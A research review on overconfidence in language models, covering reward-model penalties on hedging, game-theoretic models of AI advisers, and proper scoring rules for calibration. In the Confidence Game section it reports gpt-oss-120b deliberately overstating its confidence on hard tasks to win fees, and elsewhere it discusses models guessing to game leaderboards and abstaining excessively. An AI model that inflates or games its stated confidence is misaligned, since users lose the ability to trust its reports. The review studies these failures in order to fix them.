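The evidence that raters cause overconfidence is strongest for the loss of hedges. Reward models penalise a hedge even when the answer stays the same, and a small penalty is enough to remove most hedges. The other proposed causes explain little about wording, because a program that checks answers gives the same score with or without "I think", and human text is full of hedges. It is uncertain how much of the penalty comes from the raters and how much from the reward models.

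The reward can raise stated confidence only a little, because it was already high. With Leng and colleagues' uncorrected reward, Llama's stated confidence rose from about 94% to 99%, which still destroyed most of the information in its ratings. Instruction tuning and habits from human text are more likely than the raters' taste to explain the initial 94%.

Token probabilities can become overconfident even if raters have no taste for confidence. Sharpening them with any reward that poorly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones would have this effect, and so would training with verifiable rewards. The best-known evidence of lost calibration, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training, concerns token probabilities, so it is the least informative evidence about what raters like.

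One experiment could show more exactly how much each cause contributes. Researchers would train three copies of the same instruction-tuned model on the same prompts, some of which ask for a confidence rating. The first copy would get its reward from an ordinary reward model, the second from the same reward model with its preference for confidence removed, and the third from a program that checks answers. For ratings, removing the preference only requires changing the 2 in the PPO-C formula to 0. For hedges, researchers could use the method of Fein and colleagues, who removed the part of a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones.

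Any confidence that the second copy gained would come from sharpening or other side effects of training. The first copy's extra confidence would come from the reward model's preference for confident answers. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several values of β, because a smaller β amplifies the effects of preferences for both content and confidence. They would also need to have human raters compare answers that differ only in their hedges and ratings, since a reward model's preference for confidence may be much stronger than that of the people whose judgments it was trained on.

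## What do economic models of AI advisers predict?

Whether human experts exaggerate depends on what their audience can check, what it rewards and whether the experts know how good they are. An AI assistant has several audiences, and these conditions differ from one audience to another.

| Situation | Audience | Does the audience see the truth? | What earns the reward? | Is the reward comparative? |
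|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Raters, or a reward model trained on their choices | Only partly, since raters miss many errors | Giving the preferred answer | Yes |
| Verifiable-reward training | A program | Yes | Giving the right final answer | Only between attempts at the same problem |
| Everyday use | Users | Often only after they have relied on the answer | Getting people to rely on it | Only if users try rival assistants |

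A user's reaction changes the assistant only if it affects training, for example when the developer trains on users' ratings or keeps the version people use most.

It is also unclear how well assistants know their own reliability. Their confidence is usually better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't always guide their decisions. *Nudgeability* (2026) let reasoning models either answer a problem themselves or hand it to a tool. Inserting doubtful rather than confident words into a model's reasoning raised its use of the tool by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 experiments. Only 42% of the changed decisions were on the right problems, two points more than if decisions had been changed at random. The two main economic models in this section assume that assistants know their own reliability much better than these results suggest.

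Economic models of advisers can apply to an AI assistant even if it doesn't want a reputation, because the models show which behaviour an audience rewards, and training keeps whatever raters reward. But their equilibria assume that the audience learns how advisers behave and adjusts. A reward model usually stays fixed during a training run, so it is more like a naive audience that takes forecasts at face value, at least until the developer collects new ratings.

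### A judge choosing between two chatbots

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models the kind of comparison that raters make. A judge sees two chatbots' answers to the same question and must pick one. One chatbot has access to the right answer, perhaps through a search tool, while the other has to make something up. The judge wants to pick the informed chatbot but doesn't know which it is. Each chatbot gains only if the judge picks it.

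Suppose the question is how much a town's population changed in ten years, on a scale from −1 (the largest possible fall) to +1 (the largest possible rise), with every value equally likely. The judge has a rough estimate that is at most 0.5 too high or too low. The judge can therefore rule out any answer more than 0.5 away from the estimate, and the remaining answers are plausible.

If the informed chatbot tells the truth, its answer is always plausible. When the uninformed chatbot's answer is implausible, the judge picks the right chatbot and learns the truth. When both answers are plausible, the judge may be unable to tell which is right. If the uninformed chatbot's answers are spread over the scale in the same way as true answers, the two answers are equally likely to be right.

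A seemingly fair coin toss in these cases would encourage the uninformed chatbot to give the safest answer, 0 ("no change"). The judge's idea is more often near the middle of the scale than near the ends, so an answer of 0 is plausible 50% of the time and an answer of 1 only 25%. The uninformed chatbot would win 25% of comparisons by saying 0 and 12.5% by saying 1, so it would always say 0. The judge could then recognise "no change" as a bluff and would have no reason to keep tossing coins.

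The same incentive makes forecasters shade their forecasts towards the prior in Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputation model. Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer when two answers are plausible. The table shows how this works for the uninformed chatbot.

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Chance that it is plausible | Wins with a coin toss | How often the judge must pick it when it is plausible | Wins under this rule |
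|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 or −1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

Under this rule, every answer wins equally often, so the uninformed chatbot gains nothing by answering near the middle. The judge loses nothing by following the rule, because two plausible answers are equally likely to be right.

The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, even though the judge favours extreme answers, because the truth is the only answer the judge can never rule out. Suppose the true answer is 0. If the chatbot says 0, it wins 71% of comparisons. If it exaggerates and says 0.5, the judge rules that answer out half the time, and the chatbot wins only about 51%, even if the judge tosses a coin when neither answer is plausible.

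If n is the largest possible error in the judge's idea, the results are

chance of learning the truth = 1 − n + n²/3

chance of picking the wrong chatbot = ½ × (n − n²/3)

When n is 0.5, the judge learns the truth about 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, both answers are plausible and the judge is wrong half the time, so the overall error rate is about 21%. Halving n to 0.25 would raise the chance of learning the truth to 77% and cut the error rate to 11%.

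Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other selection rule would find the informed chatbot more often, even if the judge announced the rule in advance or made the chatbots debate. But the game also has an equilibrium in which neither chatbot's answer contains any information and the judge picks at random, so comparing chatbots can sustain honesty but doesn't guarantee it.

### Extreme answers and confident wording

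In this model, an "extreme" answer is one that seemed unlikely beforehand, however confidently it is worded. "I think the town's population doubled" is therefore extreme, while "it certainly hasn't changed" is moderate. The chatbots can only name a point on the scale and can't hedge, sound sure or say "I don't know", so the model makes no prediction about hedges and boosters. A rater who favours unexpected answers might keep assistants honest, but it doesn't follow that a rater who favours confident wording would.

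The model predicts which wrong answers an uninformed chatbot will give. In the basic version, its invented answers have exactly the same distribution as true ones, so their overall pattern doesn't reveal that they are invented. In other versions, they are skewed towards what the judge already expects, which Hörner and Onuchic interpret as sycophancy. This can happen when extreme truths are rare, or when one chatbot starts with a better reputation. If the judge initially thinks a particular chatbot is 60% likely to be the informed one, that chatbot will keep its invented answers between −0.67 and 0.67 when it is uninformed. Its rival will still use the whole scale, since it has less to gain from looking reasonable.

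### Does this resemble real rating?

The model requires exactly one of the chatbots to be informed. But in preference training, both answers often come from the same assistant, so both may be right or both wrong. Hörner and Onuchic extend their result to two imperfectly informed chatbots, as long as the weaker one's information is a degraded version of the stronger one's. Their proof doesn't cover chatbots that make independent mistakes, which is probably the more common case.

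The model also assumes, unrealistically, that the judge can rule out false answers but never true ones. In practice, a rater with a common misconception may reject the right answer. But the informed chatbot is still honest in a version of the model where the judge's idea of the answer can be off by any amount. In that version, the uninformed chatbot favours moderate answers but still sometimes gives extreme ones.

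A more serious doubt is whether raters break ties in the right way, by favouring the answer they found more surprising, and by the right amount. They lose nothing by doing this, but they also gain nothing in the comparison at hand, so they have no particular reason to do it. Hörner and Onuchic cite a study by Sharma and colleagues which found that raters in human preference data favour answers that match users' beliefs. A sensible judge would do some of this too, since answers that clash with what one knows are more often wrong. But the finding gives no sign that raters favour surprising answers in close cases.

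In this model, the assistant's honesty also depends on raters having to choose between answers. If developers instead asked raters how well informed each answer seemed, and rewarded the assistant in proportion, two equally plausible answers would earn the same reward. That would have the same effect as the coin toss and bring back the incentive to play safe.

### A user deciding whether to rely on an AI agent

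Most users have one assistant and must decide whether to trust it without comparing its answer to another. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation with an AI agent that reports its confidence before each task.

In the main example, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. Users can do it themselves, which always works but takes 0.5 worth of effort, or pay the agent a fee of 0.1 and risk failure. The agent succeeds 85% of the time on easy tasks and 15% of the time on hard ones. After the fee, delegating is worth an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the work oneself. Users should delegate only if they think the agent has at least a 60% chance of success.

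Agents differ in ability and honesty. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able ones 20%. Honest agents always report their true chance of success, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most fees. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is.

There are two rounds, and each has the same steps:

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
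3. The user decides whether to delegate.
4. If the user delegates, the agent collects its fee, even if it fails.
5. The user sees whether the agent succeeded, but only after delegating.

Strategic agents can't be honest in equilibrium. In the last round they have no reputation left to protect, so they report high confidence whenever that gets them the task. In the first round, a user who expected every agent to be honest would take high confidence as proof that the task was easy. Since easy tasks fail 15% of the time, the user would put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed.

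### When the agent inflates its confidence

How much the agent inflates its confidence depends on how much it values the current fee and how much the user trusts it. Suppose the user thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and, independently, a 50% chance of being able. The user also expects strategic agents to always report high confidence.

After a high report, the chance of success is about 62%, so the user still delegates. If the agent then fails, the user's belief that it is honest drops from 50% to 13%, and the agent gets no work in the next round. Strategic agents never send a low report, so an agent that sends one earns no fee now but proves it is honest, and the user will trust it next time.

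A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore bluff, for a fee now and a 15% chance of another, or tell the truth, for a certain fee later. If it gives the first fee a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ, bluffing pays when

δ + 0.15 × (1 − δ) > 1 − δ

which means δ has to be above 0.46. More patient agents don't become honest, because full honesty would again make lying free. In equilibrium they bluff on some hard tasks, and in this example the rate works out at about 65%. A low report then no longer proves honesty, and it leaves the user undecided about delegating next time.

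More trust can lead to more bluffing. If the user thinks the agent is 90% likely to be honest and 90% likely to be capable, the agent's reputation can survive a failure. Arghal and colleagues explain that a trusting user attributes the failure to an honest agent's bad luck. A strategic agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

Strategic agents may also report too little confidence, but only if the user thinks they outnumber honest ones. In these equilibria, a strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, and the user takes high confidence as a sign of likely failure and low confidence as a sign of likely success. If the agent claims high confidence on a hard task, the user rejects the agent and never sees the failure that would probably have followed. This is possible in theory, but it seems a strange way for users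 to interpret an assistant's reports.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it the rules, the user's beliefs and its exact chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. They tried 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability with four values of δ, and collected almost 4,000 reports.

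The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard tasks, even though it had information that its chance of success on the hard ones was only 15%. In situations where the theory predicts that a perfectly strategic agent would always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time.

Before choosing a report, the AI model had to write down the payoffs it expected. When the user was certain to delegate, it estimated on average that a high report had only a 68% chance of getting it the task. When no outcome could hurt its reputation, it expected less than half of the next fee. It usually chose the report with the higher payoff by its own estimates, so most of the shortfall in high reports came from underestimating how much the user trusted it.

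The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its report need not match its true chance of success, and that it should maximise its fees. The experiment therefore shows what this model does when given a reason to mislead, but not that preference training gave it such a reason. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions. Arghal and colleagues report the lowest rate as their main result.

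In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once directly and once as the agent in the game, and each time reported its confidence in its own answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
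| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues tried shorter prompts and longer answers but did not find out why accuracy fell. The model may have had less attention for the mathematics, in which case this part of the increase isn't strategic. The loss of information is easier to attribute to the game, in which 56% of the reports were exactly 1 and the model's confidence became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

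### Exaggeration that listeners can undo

Other language models have exaggerated in a far less harmful way. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in a classic economics game. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a listener, who wants to guess the number correctly. The adviser wants the guess to be slightly too high.

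If the adviser wants the guess to be 0.12 too high, in theory the most it can credibly tell the listener is whether the number is above or below 0.26. Anything more precise would give it a reason to lie. The language models instead typically added their bias to the true number, so 0.50 became 0.62. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gains the adviser nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

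Some of these models could follow the strategic approach when given a hint. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages when told how many intervals the theory allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability but didn't use it unprompted.

gpt-oss-120b's exaggeration probably did more damage partly because it had only two possible reports. Adding 0.12 to every number keeps different numbers distinct, but with two reports, an exaggerated report on a hard task is identical to an honest report on an easy one. A confidence scale has a similar problem because it stops at 100%. The prompts also differed, so a single experiment with both kinds of scale would be a better test.

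### What the user loses

In the Confidence Game, delegating an easy task gains the user 0.25 and delegating a hard one loses 0.45, so one successful bluff on a hard task cancels the benefit of almost two easy ones. Arghal and colleagues used the language model's bluffing rates to calculate how much worse off users would be overall than with an agent that was always honest.

Users who take the reports at face value lose 68% of the potential gain, averaged over all the beliefs and values of δ. Arghal and colleagues attribute 71% of this loss to missing information. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs could not recover that part, because high reports look the same on easy and hard tasks. Every user therefore loses about 48% of the potential gain, and only those who are too trusting lose a further 20% or so.

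These averages assume that the share of honest agents matches what the user believes. If every agent is strategic, trusting users are better off without an agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Even if all of them are able, users lose 36% of the potential gain.

The 68% estimate is partly theoretical. The experiment measured only first-round reports. For the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs, Arghal and colleagues followed their theory and assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence.

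### How people respond to an AI's uncertainty

The user in the Confidence Game updates their beliefs perfectly, which real people don't. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) consider the user's side in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*. They argue that, over repeated decisions, users learn from an AI's stated uncertainty when to accept its answers and when to check them.

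In their framework, the AI gives a recommendation and indicates how uncertain it is, and the user either accepts the recommendation or makes the effort to verify it. The AI reports uncertainty in a fixed way, so "strategic" refers to the effect on the user, not to any attempt by the AI to mislead. In a pilot study with 180 people, Doula and colleagues gave participants feedback on each decision and used a scoring rule that rewarded good decisions. Participants verified more often and, according to Arghal and colleagues, blindly accepted about half as many wrong recommendations.

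Unlike in the Confidence Game, participants in this study found out whether the AI was right after every decision, including those where they hadn't relied on it. An agent in the Confidence Game can avoid being tested by discouraging the user from relying on it.

Other experiments confirm that signs of uncertainty change what people do, though not always for the better. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 78% of wrong moves in the generic condition and 36% in the hedged one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying uncertainty. Showing it for individual tokens made people more likely to agree with the AI but no better at finding its errors. Showing it for the relations between parts of an answer led people to check less themselves, apparently because they relied on the display instead. Even an honest signal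 can mislead people if they treat it as a substitute for checking.

### Why the two main models disagree

Hörner and Onuchic find that competition for a judge's approval can keep an informed chatbot honest, while Arghal and colleagues find that a strategic agent never reports its confidence honestly. These findings disagree less than they seem to, because in both models an adviser bluffs when it has a poor chance of being right. Hörner and Onuchic's uninformed chatbot has no way to admit ignorance, and admitting it would lose the chatbot every comparison, because the judge would then know which chatbot to pick.

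The models differ on what protects the audience from bluffing. The judge has some idea of the right answer before choosing, so may reject a bluff before it earns anything. The user can detect a bluff only after paying the fee, and even then can't be sure, because honest agents also fail.

Hörner and Onuchic also consider a single chatbot whose answer the judge can accept or reject in favour of a fixed alternative. An informed chatbot can still be honest in this version, while an uninformed one in some cases gives extreme answers too often. The judge's own knowledge therefore seems to matter more than competition between chatbots in keeping the informed one honest, and it doesn't have to be very good. Even with n at its maximum of 1, the informed chatbot can be honest, and the judge picks the wrong chatbot only a third of the time.

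That kind of knowledge helps much less in judging confidence. Someone who roughly knows a town's population can reject an absurd figure, but has no similar sense of whether the assistant should be 60% or 95% sure of its answer. Judging an answer's content is therefore closer to Hörner and Onuchic's model, where the audience can reject some bluffs immediately, while judging its confidence is closer to the Confidence Game, where the audience has to rely on the agent's record.

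## What would make honest confidence pay?

In the Confidence Game, a strategic agent overstates its confidence because it collects the fee even when it fails. A developer can instead reward a model for confidence that matches its chance of being right, if the developer can check its answers. Proper scoring rules do this for a single forecaster, and researchers have started to train language models with them. The rules work best on short questions with known answers, and they can fail when only the best forecaster gets a reward.

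### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p but reports q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, which depends only on p. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty.

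Other reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. The table compares the Brier penalty with the plain distance between the report and what happened, for a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain.

| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
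| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the forecaster should say 100%. Each extra point of confidence reduces the penalty when it rains and increases it equally when it doesn't, and rain is more likely. The Brier score squares the distance, so large errors count for more and the forecaster does best by saying 70%. But it penalizes small exaggerations only slightly, since saying 80% adds just 0.01 to the expected penalty.

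### Making "I don't know" worth saying

A test can also reward honesty without asking for a probability. Kalai and colleagues, who blamed ordinary grading for encouraging models to guess, develop this idea further in a later paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that each question should state how wrong answers count. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

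p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip.)

The Brier score is closely related to threshold grading. An equivalent version of the test gives 1 point for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Imagine putting the same question to a model at every threshold from 0 to 1, with the model answering whenever its confidence q is above the threshold. Its average score is

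½ × [1 + correct − (q − correct)²]

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rewarding a model for being right and subtracting the Brier penalty is therefore the same as grading it at all thresholds at once.

Telling a model about the penalty isn't enough to make it respond properly. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

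Smaller models may ignore the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models abstained more when given the option explicitly, but not when the penalty for a mistake increased. Even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right, the threshold barely affected their choices.

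### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can instead build the scoring rule into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, to give an answer and a stated confidence. They used the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be right, which makes p² as large as possible, and stating its true confidence, which makes the penalty (q − p)² zero.

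The point for a right answer is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper rules have this problem even with the extra point. The logarithmic rule, for example, scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is whether its answer was right or wrong. With a point added for a right answer, an honest model that is 50% sure has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Honesty earns a higher expected reward than this strategy only when the model is more than about 65% sure.

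Damani and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so low confidence was often justified.

| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
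| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The HotpotQA figures imply that the model with the correctness-only reward stated almost 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Adding the Brier term to the reward raised the AUROC to 0.69. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Even with the Brier term, the ECE on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21.

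*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule and avoided the incentive to give wrong answers by applying the reward only to the confidence the model states after writing its answer. On trivia questions, this cut the ECE of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Leng and colleagues' two corrected rewards, which don't check answers against the facts, left the ECE at 0.33 and 0.36 in the same test.

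The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on common-sense questions it went from 0.282 to 0.293. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Can better calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that the reward barely reduced accuracy, but Ma and colleagues got a worse result when they used it on Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for training that rewarded only correctness. The difference was much smaller when averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, at 56.5% compared with 57.4%.

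Ma and colleagues attribute the conflict to the link between confidence and correctness. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, training that makes right answers more likely also raises its confidence, but improving the calibration of an overconfident model requires lowering it.

Their solution applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate confidence reward only to the stated confidence number. Average accuracy was 60.8% and the ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 under Damani and colleagues' reward.

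### Why rewarding correctness alone can make confidence less useful

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, argue that rewarding only correctness also works against good token probabilities. They compare the average log probability of the tokens in a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Ideally, the right answer would always have the higher average.

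They prove that correctness-only training increases the average gap between right and wrong answers. But a larger average gap doesn't mean the model ranks more pairs correctly. Suppose the gaps for three pairs are 5, −1 and −1. The average is 1, but the model ranks only the first pair correctly. If all three gaps were 0.5, the model would rank every pair correctly, but the average would be only 0.5. Training that rewards the average gap would favor the first case.

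Wang and colleagues therefore replace the average gap with a penalty that is large for wrongly ranked pairs and gives little credit for widening a gap that is already large:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(−gap))

The penalties add up to 2.63 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so training now favours the second. In the experiments, ordinary training made the ranking worse as accuracy rose. The new method improved the ranking by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy was about as good or better.

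The proof shows that training on correctness alone isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but it doesn't show that such training must make the ranking worse. The evidence of harm comes from the experiments. The ranking also measures discrimination, not calibration.

### Long answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some much less certain than others, so one confidence figure for the whole text isn't very useful. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have a model list its claims and give a confidence for each. They argue that adding a Brier term to the reward gives "weak and brittle" learning signals in this setting, because the training algorithm compares whole responses that make different claims.

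For example, suppose one response makes ten claims with 50% confidence and gets five right. It is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier penalty of 0.25. Another response makes ten easier claims with 100% confidence and gets nine right. It is overconfident, but its average penalty is 0.10. The algorithm would reinforce the second response because its claims were easier. Liu and Wang also found that when they trained a model for accuracy and calibration together, it tended to become highly confident in everything.

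In one training method, a second language model corrects the confidence figures in a response but leaves the claims unchanged. Preference training then teaches the original model to prefer the corrected version. Because the claims are the same, the two versions differ only in confidence. A later stage rewards accurate claims without changing how the model learned to state its confidence. Each right claim adds 0.4 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.6, which is threshold grading with t at 0.6.

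The results are mixed. In biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy, also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. On a broader set of questions, the ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136, and the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong, rose from 0.54 to 0.67. Readers can still use claim-by-claim confidence to ignore any claim below a level they choose.

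### When only the best forecaster wins

As the earlier rain example showed, even a proper scoring rule rewards exaggeration when only the highest score wins a prize. Witkowski and colleagues give the real example of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, run by the data science competition company Kaggle. The winner said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then chose the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five.

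Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice in every case unless it picks its winner partly at random. Without that randomness, a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while forecasters can report any of infinitely many probabilities. Some dishonest report must therefore do as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. If each forecaster's score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, then with n forecasters

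chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Forecasters can't control their rivals' scores, so they can improve their chances of winning only by improving their own expected score. The Brier score makes honesty the best way to do that. The table shows the chance of winning for a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and faces one rival, who reports 70%.

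| Report | Highest score wins | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 71% | 70% | 49.995% |
| 100% | 70% | 45.5% |

However, the lottery needs many events to identify the best forecaster reliably. If the chance of rain is 70%, someone who says 70% wins a single lottery against someone who says 50% only 52% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the better forecaster in this example wins the prize about 66% of the time after 100 events and 90% after 1,000. Giving the prize for the highest total score would pick the better of two honest forecasters about 98% of the time after 100 events, but it would also give them a reason not to be honest.

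### Comparing AI answers and ranking models

Asking raters to choose between two answers can reward exaggerated confidence, even if the raters learn the truth and apply a proper scoring rule to each pair. Suppose both answers are the same and have a 70% chance of being right, but one states 70% confidence and the other 99%. If raters pick the answer with the better Brier score, they will pick the exaggerated one whenever the answers are right, which is 70% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score it about 0.85 points higher.

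Developers could avoid this by using each answer's score directly as the reward, as Damani and colleagues do. If they need to compare answers in pairs, they could choose the preferred one by lottery. The exaggerated answer would then win only 46% of comparisons, so training would favour the honest one.

Most public leaderboards also reward guessing. On the factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

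Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But when the scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

A leaderboard that used a proper score would remove the reward for blind guessing, although developers might still exaggerate to reach the top. This is less of a problem on a long test. If two models give the same answers to 100 unrelated questions, and each answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model that reports 70% confidence will outscore the one that reports 100% more than 99.9% of the time. Exaggeration is more tempting on short tests, or when many questions depend on the same fact. Publishing the scores would help, as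 long as buyers paid more attention to them than to the ranking.

The choice of rule also matters, because proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski and colleagues show that if the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 51% gets a better expected score than one of 90% under the Brier rule, but a worse one under the spherical rule, which is also proper.

### What raters could do differently

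Raters should rely less on tone if they are given the correct answer. In the small test described earlier, people who could see the right answers rated hedged and plain versions almost equally. Raters would still need a fixed rule for scoring confidence, because on a single correct answer, 99% looks better than 70% even when 70% was the honest figure.

Developers could also have raters judge the content without seeing hedges or confidence ratings, and use a scoring rule to grade the confidence separately. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' general impression of a text affected how they judged its details, so telling them to ignore the tone may not be enough. Ma and colleagues and Bani-Harouni and colleagues make a similar separation in training, using different rewards for the answer and the confidence.

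Including questions that nobody can answer would also help, as Backus and Little's work on human experts suggests. Suppose a model has no reliable answer to some questions and can't tell which of them are unanswerable. It earns a point for guessing correctly, or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question. If its guesses are right on 20% of the answerable questions, saying "I don't know" earns more points on average than guessing when more than one in six of these questions are unanswerable. The unanswerable questions would have to look like ordinary ones, or the model could learn to say "I don't know" only to them.

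### What scoring rules can't fix

Many questions have no answer that a developer can check, such as how to handle a difficult conversation or whether an essay is persuasive. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could judge correctness for these. But if that judge prefers confident wording, training would again reward answers for sounding confident.

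A model can also know its chance of being right and still report something else. In the Confidence Game, a language model bluffed even though it had been told its exact chance of success. A proper scoring rule discourages this only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence. If a model receives the Brier-based reward plus a bonus of b × q for sounding sure, its best report is

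q = p + b/2

up to a maximum of 100%. With b at 0.2, a model that is 70% sure should say 80%. On a reward model's scale, a gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer full confidence to none only 55% of the time, so even a weak taste for confidence can undo some of the benefit of honest scoring. The same would happen if a developer rewarded a model for how often users relied on it.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. In Moon's experiment, models that could abstain answered only 7% of questions at a threshold of 50%. One of them, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions, although it would have got 32% of those right. With 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the models averaged only 0.025 points per question more than if they had never answered. If they had answered exactly the questions they could get right, that gain would have been 0.237.

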